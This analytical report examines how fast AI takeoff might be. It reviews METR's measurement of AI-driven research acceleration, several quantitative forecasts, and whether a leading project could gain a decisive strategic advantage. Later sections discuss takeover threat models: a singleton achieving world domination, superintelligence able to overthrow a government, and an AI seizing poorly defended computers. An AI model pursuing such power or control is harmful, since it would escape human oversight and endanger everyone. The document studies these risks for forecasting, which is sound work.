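A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published their findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

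METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is in the middle of the range in the table. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

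The figure warrants caution. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate their later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Most of the tasks also have clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

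Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as its threshold, so it matters whether the speed-up from AI is slightly under or slightly over double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as large but less than a doubling. A private version called it plausible that the company had already passed a doubling, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

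### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can double the pace of research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster even if the supply of human researchers and compute stopped growing.

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research effort × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of software progress > 1

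They set the returns at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity, they use the historical relationship between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a full point takes about 15% better software (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15). To keep the acceleration going, that extra point has to make researchers productive enough to find the next 15% at least as quickly, even though improvements have become harder to find. With returns of 1, that takes about 15% more research effort, which is where their 15% threshold comes from.

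Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, and they spread that gain over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

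The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold gain is the researchers' own estimate and covers only the human part of research. If total research effort rose 1.6-fold, the figure falls to about 3% per point.

But an average over 18 months can hide a recent rise. If AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points, and four times as productive by the end of the next six, the recent gain would be about 18% a point, which is above the threshold. The growth in AI use during 2026 makes some such rise likely. Whitfill and Cunningham consider the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the calculation, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

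The assumed returns of 1 are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. So research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If software progress has not sped up to match, the returns are below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%. AI companies could narrow this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and how fast their software efficiency is improving.

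### Effects outside AI research

Self-sustaining acceleration could also stay narrow. In one of the models that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI rapidly improves at tasks whose results a computer can check, including improving algorithms, while its broader abilities improve much more slowly. Science and industry would see breakthroughs in some areas and little change in others. This matches the pattern of 2026 better than Christiano's broad economic transformation or Yudkowsky's sudden gain in generality. The unevenness may not last, because a narrow system could discover how AI could learn more efficiently from little data, which would help with everything else.

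Christiano's main prediction is about the economy, where AI's effects were still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey is consistent with Christiano's prediction, since AI's contribution can grow exponentially for years before it shows up in national statistics.

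The growth rate of AI companies' revenue is more useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about threefold a year, with Anthropic among the exceptions. Christiano calculated that, for AI that fully substitutes for human labour, the line between a slow and a fast takeoff is at almost exactly this rate. Revenue is a rough measure of AI's output, because users may gain far more from AI than they pay for it. But if output kept growing much faster than threefold a year until AI rivalled the whole human economy, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even if weaker systems had come first at every step.

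## What the quantitative forecasts say about takeoff

Several groups have built models that turn estimates of research returns, compute and automation into a forecast of how long takeoff will last. The forecasts range from a few months to more than a decade, partly because the groups disagree about AI and partly because they define the start and end of takeoff differently.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

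Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy assumes that, even with 2020 algorithms, some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI that could do all cognitive work, and a smaller amount would have been enough for 20% of it. In the model, takeoff lasts as long as it takes effective compute to grow from the smaller amount to the larger.

If the gap is a factor of 10,000, crossing it takes four years when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and two years when AI speeds up research enough to make that growth a hundredfold a year. In Davidson's model, the help from AI increases along the way, because each newly automated task frees people to work on the rest. His central estimate for crossing the gap was about three years.

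With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AI able to do all cognitive work in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that estimates the compute requirement in the same way, gives 2034. If the gap stays the same size, faster growth should also shorten the takeoff. But the size of the gap was a judgement, and data on compute growth do not test it.

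### How much progress fits into a year

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into the first year after AI research is fully automated. They define full automation as the point when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They assume compute stays fixed throughout.

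Their simulation draws its inputs at random, many times over, from these ranges:

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32-fold, median 8 | Small surveys of researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research effort (r), reduced to allow for compute | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past growth of research effort and efficiency, then adjusted by judgement |
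| Room for improvement before software hits a ceiling | A factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ | A comparison with human learning, then guesswork |

A fourth input, p, measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If p is 0.3, for example, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last at the median r of 1.2, 86% at an r of 3.6 and 137% at an r of 0.4. The model also lowers r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

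Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years will. They estimate about a 40% chance that three years of progress will happen within four months. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely write a consistent story, and the first version of ChatGPT.

The initial speed-up explains most of this result. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress. With fixed compute, software therefore has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year, and twenty times as fast to produce ten. Their range for the initial speed-up, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, gives a 60% chance of at least sixfold and a 17% chance of at least twentyfold. The headline figures would hardly change if software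 kept its initial faster pace for the whole year, because later acceleration in some runs and slowdown in others roughly cancel out.

That makes the evidence for the initial speed-up important, but there is little of it. Five researchers estimated how much AI of this kind would speed up overall progress. Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5, which implies a tenfold speed-up of software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the implied figure for software was 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below both software figures.

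They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. It leaves out growth in compute, which would speed up progress, and any pause to check that the AI is safe, which would slow it down. The results are similar in a variant where developers use some of the gains to shorten training runs, and in another where automation arrives gradually. Thirty years of progress in one year would require software to improve by a factor of about 10³⁰, or a new approach to AI that depends less heavily on compute.

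### From AI 2027 to research taste

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts superhuman coders in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. For its takeoff forecast, the team listed milestones between the two and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI. It then divided those times by the expected speed-up from AI. If humans alone would need four years for a step and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes about ten months. Using their own model, Davidson and Houlden calculate about a 20% chance of a faster intelligence explosion than the scenario's median.

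In December 2025 the team replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, which divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, so a project can run experiments faster. In the second, it automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The third begins once AI matches the best human researcher at this too, and the project no longer needs human researchers. Any intelligence explosion would happen in this last stage.

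The AI Futures Project expects research taste to matter most in a fast takeoff, because better taste gets more out of each experiment, while faster coding stops helping once a project has no spare compute for experiments. In its model, the fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste would keep progress accelerating even without extra compute or better coding.

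This depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than research problems get harder. Suppose better taste doubles the pace of research. The next doubling will come sooner than the last only if it requires less than twice as much research. If it requires 1.4 times as much, it will take 70% as long, which is about what the AI 2027 forecast assumed. If it requires 2.4 times as much, it will take 20% longer.

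In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first takes three months, ten doublings take six and a half years, compared with under ten months at the AI 2027 rate. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Takeoff in the model is faster than these figures suggest because the model also includes growing compute and better coding.

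Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from one input, how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The team estimated it from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures of ability. This is indirect evidence, because being good at a game or an exam may have little to do with choosing experiments. Eli Lifland, who leads the modelling, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that almost nobody had publicly studied this input.

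With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. Lifland's own forecasts are 30% and 60%. Lifland raised the three-year figure by 17 percentage points to account for things the model leaves out, mainly research that needs less compute and AI that helps to design and produce chips. So more than a quarter of the 60% comes from judgement added after the simulation, on top of the judgement used to choose its inputs.

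On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with a 20% chance of more than about ten years. The median time from automated coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything was 1.25 years, although Lifland's median dates for the two milestones were about three years apart. These figures are consistent because, when waiting times have long tails, the median of the total is generally not the sum of the medians. If the wait for automated coding and the takeoff after it were independent and each equally likely to last one, two or ten years, the median for each would be two years, but the median for the total would be eleven.

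In the model, the two periods are related. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up faster than in AI 2027, about twice the share among all simulations. Lifland's explanation is that if research improves capability a lot before this milestone, it should do so afterwards too. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the team, is less sure and suspects that a hardware overhang could make a late takeoff extremely fast.

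### Did the 2026 revisions change takeoff?

The first revision mainly moved the starting date earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that beats top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected gap between the milestones barely changed. The dates moved partly because of new data on time horizons, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one.

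In August the AI Futures Project added another way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above their normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times their normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. This puts the automated coder in spring 2028, close to the estimates based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three estimates.

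In the August version, developers must also complete training runs before they benefit from better software, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland's estimate of how quickly taste improves went up slightly, which makes takeoff faster. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, made two adjustments outside the model. One gives a quarter of the simulations a takeoff of at least six months, to allow for unknown steps that must happen in order. The other caps many of the long takeoffs at two, five or ten years, to allow for AI that speeds up chip production.

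In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger revision to account for the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI implied by METR's report on Anthropic. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters on the team now expect full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In July, Kokotajlo had told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median was the end of 2028.

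The same update gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Even the bottom of that range requires at least a 35% chance that AI passes through both full automation and top-expert ability within the next fourteen months. The November revision therefore implies a fast takeoff as well as an early one, at least up to top-expert AI.

Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives full automation in mid to late 2027, and an extrapolation of how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work gives mid-2028. When they kept only the full model's simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved that date later.

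The filtered result deserves less trust than the simple extrapolations. If a model gives an event a 4% chance and the event happens, the simulations that survive the filter are the model's most extreme ones, and they tend to have fast feedback later too. It is right to infer fast later feedback if strong feedback caused the surprise, but if the cause was something the model leaves out, such as a one-off gain from a new kind of training, the surviving runs would predict acceleration that never comes. The team could not firmly establish why its model had failed, and the 1.7-fold estimate is also uncertain.

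Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not all went as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts full automation in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence that year as expected rather than merely possible. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nothing slows development. This is compatible with the view behind Christiano's 2018 essay, which argued for a slow takeoff, that weaker systems come first.

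### A simpler model without an explosion

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and some of them have an enormous effect. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that a single one, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a model with only eight parameters, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its main equation is:

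dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so at 90% automation each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour, and at 99% a hundred times as much. The exponent α greatly reduces the effect of this extra labour. With an α of 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold rise in labour per task makes software progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

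The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. In Kwa's range, getting from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. In it, AI never automates the last tasks and research taste has no separate role, so the model cannot produce the feedback that drives the AI Futures Model's fastest takeoffs. Yet in most runs the output of research rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, partly because compute keeps growing. If that is roughly right, AI could become extremely powerful within a decade without a software intelligence explosion. However, Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses, and the model cannot be checked against the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

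### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took the slower side in a November debate with Kokotajlo. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises their main disagreement as the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

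Erdil's main reason is doubt about a software intelligence explosion. An explosion would require the feedback loop to continue through many tenfold improvements before fading, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. He doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the evidence is too weak to make it likely. His earlier work supports this doubt. He helped produce the estimate of r for computer chess, which was slightly below 1, and Forethought cites a 2025 article in which he and Matthew Barnett doubted that an explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold gain is about one year of progress at the recent pace of growth in effective compute, while Davidson and Houlden's lowest ceiling allows a millionfold gain.

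Kokotajlo replies that weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. He may be right, but his argument assumes that AI can fix these weaknesses with the data and chips it has, which Erdil doubts.

Erdil expects AI to keep improving. For 2027, he expects robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games. His forecast has changed since an earlier conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in which he and Tamay Besiroglu defended the view that human-level AI was about three decades away.

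Kokotajlo's median date for full automation is 2027 and Erdil's is 2040, but these medians make their disagreement look larger than it is. If both expect either an explosion soon or a long wait, a modest change in the odds can move the median by a decade. Both said in the debate that the difference between their probabilities matters little for whether the world needs a plan.

### The forecasts compared

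| Forecast | Start | End | Length, date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson for Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% | About 3 years |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About a year |
| Davidson and Houlden for Forethought, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 3 or 10 years' worth of progress | Within a year: about 60% for 3, 20% for 10 |
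| Lifland for the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| METR, February 2026 | Early 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, reported by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
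| Patel, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, in the debate hosted by Patel, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |

Only the first four rows measure the length of takeoff, and they cover different stretches of it. Davidson's three-year period ends where Davidson and Houlden's one-year period begins, so someone who accepts both could expect a takeoff of about four years in total. If they counted from the automated coder instead, the same events would be a two-year takeoff. The other rows combine the length of takeoff with the time before it starts.

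Most of the remaining spread in the forecasts comes from two assumptions. The first, which matters more, is whether AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks it probably cannot, Davidson and Houlden put the probability that it can at about 60% at the start, and in the AI Futures Model it depends on how quickly research taste improves. The second is how much research speeds up as soon as AI takes it over. An eightfold jump in software progress gives a dramatic year even if the pace never rises again, but a twofold jump with fixed compute leaves overall progress no faster than it is today.

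Little data supports either assumption. Forecasters have measured the growth of compute, the length of tasks AI can complete and, less precisely, the growth of software efficiency. These measurements mostly help to date the start of takeoff. Estimates of the size of the initial jump, the improvement of research taste and the distance to the ceiling are judgements, often made by the same few people, who read and borrow from each other's work. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and that he expected little evidence about takeoff over the following year. METR's report provided some evidence sooner than he expected, but it describes the approach to full automation, and nobody has yet observed what happens after that.

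## Whether a small lead becomes a decisive one

If takeoff is short enough, the first project to begin it could finish before any other starts. Bostrom based his argument for a single winner on how the length of takeoff compares with the gap between projects. If the nearest rival is six months behind and takeoff lasts a week, the leader reaches superintelligence while the rival still has almost six months of ordinary work left before its own takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects overlap for nine and a half years, and others have time to join them. In a takeoff of a year or two, the outcome depends on how the gap changes during takeoff.

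Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage. The forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, an advantage sufficient for a project to "achieve complete world domination". Such a project could keep every rival from catching up and so become a singleton, a single agent that nobody else can challenge. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 5* (2020), a lead of a few months in reaching superintelligence might be enough. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of the same chapter, suggests that a singleton could prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave society alone.

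### A four-month lead

Suppose two projects follow the same path four months apart. Software quality takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the rival's in this case, and in cases where progress is steady or slowing.

| Months since the leader started | Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last |
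|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (rival starts) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 24 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When the rival starts, the leader is less than one doubling ahead. After about 17 months, the leader has completed nine doublings and the rival about 4.4, a lead of 4.6 doublings, or roughly 24-fold. The rival is still four months behind, but the leader now makes far more progress in four months than it did at the start.

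With a constant doubling time, a four-month lead is always 0.9 doublings, so the ratio between the leader and the follower never changes. However fast growth is, a small lead becomes a large one only if the growth rate keeps rising. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists this widening gap as one of the dangers of self-improvement, because it makes it more likely that the winner takes all.

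The 24-fold figure depends heavily on when the two projects are compared, since the curve becomes infinite shortly before month 19 and no real project could follow it that far. It also depends on the original lead. If the rival had been one month behind instead of four, the leader's advantage at the same point would have been only 3.4-fold. If both projects hit a ceiling after nine doublings, the rival would catch up four months after the leader stopped, so the leader would have only those four months to use its advantage.

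### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local growth

The two projects in the illustration learn nothing from each other or from anyone else. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, mainly about whether AI progress could be this local. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

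The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build ever better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But better tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that to be effective, most tools need not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

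Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools helped people work but could not redesign the human brains that did the inventing, which he considered the most important part of the process. An AI able to redesign itself at every level would have no such fixed part, so he expected it either to stall or to improve explosively ("FOOM" in the debate's slang).

Hanson saw no reason why an AI's early gains should compound more than those of a human team with good tools. He also pointed out that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, whereas competitors shared the gains from farming and industry much more evenly. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, a trend he expected to continue.

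Engelbart's failure is good evidence that useful tools don't give a small team a runaway lead while people do most of the work, but much weaker evidence about AI that does all the work. However, Yudkowsky's reply explains why growth might be explosive better than it explains why only one project would grow that way. If the same improvements reached several companies, they could all accelerate together. Grace adds in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion that until a system produces most of its own improvements, they come mainly from the rest of the world, which must then be improving about as fast. That suggests the leader will have close rivals when it begins to produce most of its own improvements, though, as the illustration shows, they may not stay close.

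### When trade beats working alone

Ben Hoffman pointed out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that the argument for a single winner relies on an unstated assumption that self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI, not just a fast one. Suppose a project working alone doubles its capability every six months, while companies that trade improvements double theirs every four. After two years, the solitary project is 16 times as capable as at the start and the others are 64 times as capable, so the solitary project would lose a small lead despite improving quickly.

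Hoffman then models an AI that can either improve its own software or earn money to buy hardware. Its capability depends on S^α × H^β, where S is software and H is hardware. To become capable as quickly as possible, the AI should spend this share of its effort on software:

share spent on software = α ÷ (α + β)

If software and hardware matter equally, the AI spends half its effort on each. If software matters twice as much (α is twice β), it spends two-thirds on software. The share stays the same if hardware gets steadily cheaper or the AI's work steadily earns more. So even an AI that is very good at improving itself has a reason to take part in the wider economy.

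Trade does not necessarily prevent a single winner. In the model, an AI can buy hardware but has to develop its own software, so a project that keeps its algorithms secret can gain an advantage while buying the same chips as everyone else. Hoffman thinks a single winner is unlikely if developers share their algorithms or license them for a fee, because anyone could then assemble a leading system whenever it was profitable.

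*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that sharing can also affect whether an explosion happens. It defines a recursive reproduction number, which compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further research has become. As with Yudkowsky's k, gains grow from one development cycle to the next only if this number is above 1. With several organisations, the number for the whole field also includes what each gains from the others' improvements.

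Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two. None could sustain acceleration alone, but with sharing each reaches 1.1 (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25), so their progress speeds up. If one laboratory kept its work secret and received nothing from the others, its number would fall to 0.6 and theirs to 0.85, and the acceleration would end for all three. Secrecy is much more attractive to a laboratory whose own work already gives it a number above 1, because it can keep accelerating without help.

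Sharing may therefore keep developers closer together while making takeoff faster for everyone. In Burtsev's simulations, the first developer to reach human-level AI takes another 2.8 years to reach superintelligence when developers share freely, and 6.1 years when they mostly keep their work to themselves. The developers that share are faster even though Burtsev gives them 20% less research effort. But Burtsev chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured how much one AI developer's improvements raise another's productivity.

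### What narrows the gap and what widens it

Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap narrows if information leaks, if competitors share technical standards, or if they need supplies from one another. It widens if resources are unequal or if a design depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with the list, so their dispute was about which conditions would matter most for AI. He added that an AI able to take over poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

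Advances in AI commonly leak to competitors in several ways. Researchers publish ideas, and they take what they know with them when they change employers. Competitors can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers distillation and hiring as ways for companies with little compute to catch up.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Under full automation, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips and the same software could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. If λ is 0.5, the growth equation implies that its software would improve about a third as fast, so the first doubling would take 14 months instead of 4.5. Assuming that both projects follow the same path therefore overstates how fast a rival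 with less compute would improve.

Secrecy also becomes easier as AI takes over research. A company can use its best model internally without selling access to it, which prevents outsiders from querying the model to distil it. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies already use new systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. With fewer human researchers, fewer people would know the company's methods and be able to take them to a competitor.

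Theft could undo much of the leader's advantage. A rival that stole a copy of the leader's system would catch up to where the leader was when the copy was made. But if progress is accelerating, even a recent copy quickly goes out of date. In the illustration, a copy that was two months old at month 17 would cut the leader's advantage from 24-fold to about eightfold. The rival would also need enough chips to make full use of the copy.

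Leaks matter even if takeoff is fairly gradual. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considers a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. A 30-year technological lead in the Industrial Revolution would correspond to about four months to three years in such a takeoff. Kokotajlo argues that 30-year leads have historically been enough for one nation to dominate others, and that a project could preserve its lead by hoarding innovations.

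The calculation assumes that secrets don't leak much faster as progress speeds up. If they leaked ten times as fast, a three-year lead might shrink to a few months. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the essay's key arguments was seriously flawed, and offered an improved version. The essay still gives a good reason to doubt that gradual progress rules out a single winner, but the historical comparison cannot show how quickly AI secrets would spread.

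### How close developers were in 2026

The best data on gaps compare closed models with open ones, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI measures how long ago the best closed models reached the current level of the best open models.

| Ability | Date of the finding | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
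| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month average gap covers models released since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October. The longer gaps from the autumn, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are for particular skills, so they don't show that the overall gap had widened further.

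Estimates of a lead can differ depending on what is measured. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. This suggests that leads can shrink quickly, but it doesn't refute Amodei, who was talking about cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity is at the lower end of his range.

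Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. The private tests could overstate the gap, because outside companies often run the open models for the testers and sometimes run them badly.

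The leading closed developers are closer to one another. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access to it. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. This suggests that none of the three had a lasting lead among models shown to outsiders, but the rankings leave out models that the companies kept to themselves.

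A gap in months is also a poor guide to how long catching up will take. It usually measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, which scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. Suppose the rival in the illustration cannot automate its research and keeps doubling its software every 4.5 months. At month 17, the rival is where the leader was about seven months earlier, but it needs another 27 months to reach the leader's month-17 level.

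The data from 2026 therefore support Hanson's view that AI improvements spread quickly, at least while people still do much of the research. They suggest that several companies are likely to approach full automation of research within months of each other. They are much weaker evidence about what happens after that, because no company has yet had a fully automated research workforce to keep to itself.

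### From better AI to power over rivals

The type of takeoff affects who can turn a lead into power. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues argue that acceleration through software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company, since the owner of the most chips and best algorithms needs little from anyone else. If progress also requires better chips, the companies and countries that make them gain influence. If it requires many new factories, mines and power plants, power spreads further, and countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China, become more important.

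Even a very large lead in software may not produce an equally large lead in wealth or weapons. In the illustration, the leader's software improves about 500-fold, which gives it far more AI researchers but no additional factories. Chan and colleagues point out that experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulation could all delay new technology, even with superhuman AI. If a new weapon takes a year to build, a four-month lead in designing it may end before the weapon is ready.

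The leader would also start out small relative to the world. The *Superintelligence 7* discussion considers an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano replies that even that increase would give the team only a modest share of world output. He thinks others would be more likely to seize an economically dominant company's assets by force than the company would be to seize theirs. He is more concerned that the relative value of different resources could change suddenly. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%, though he considers this fairly unlikely.

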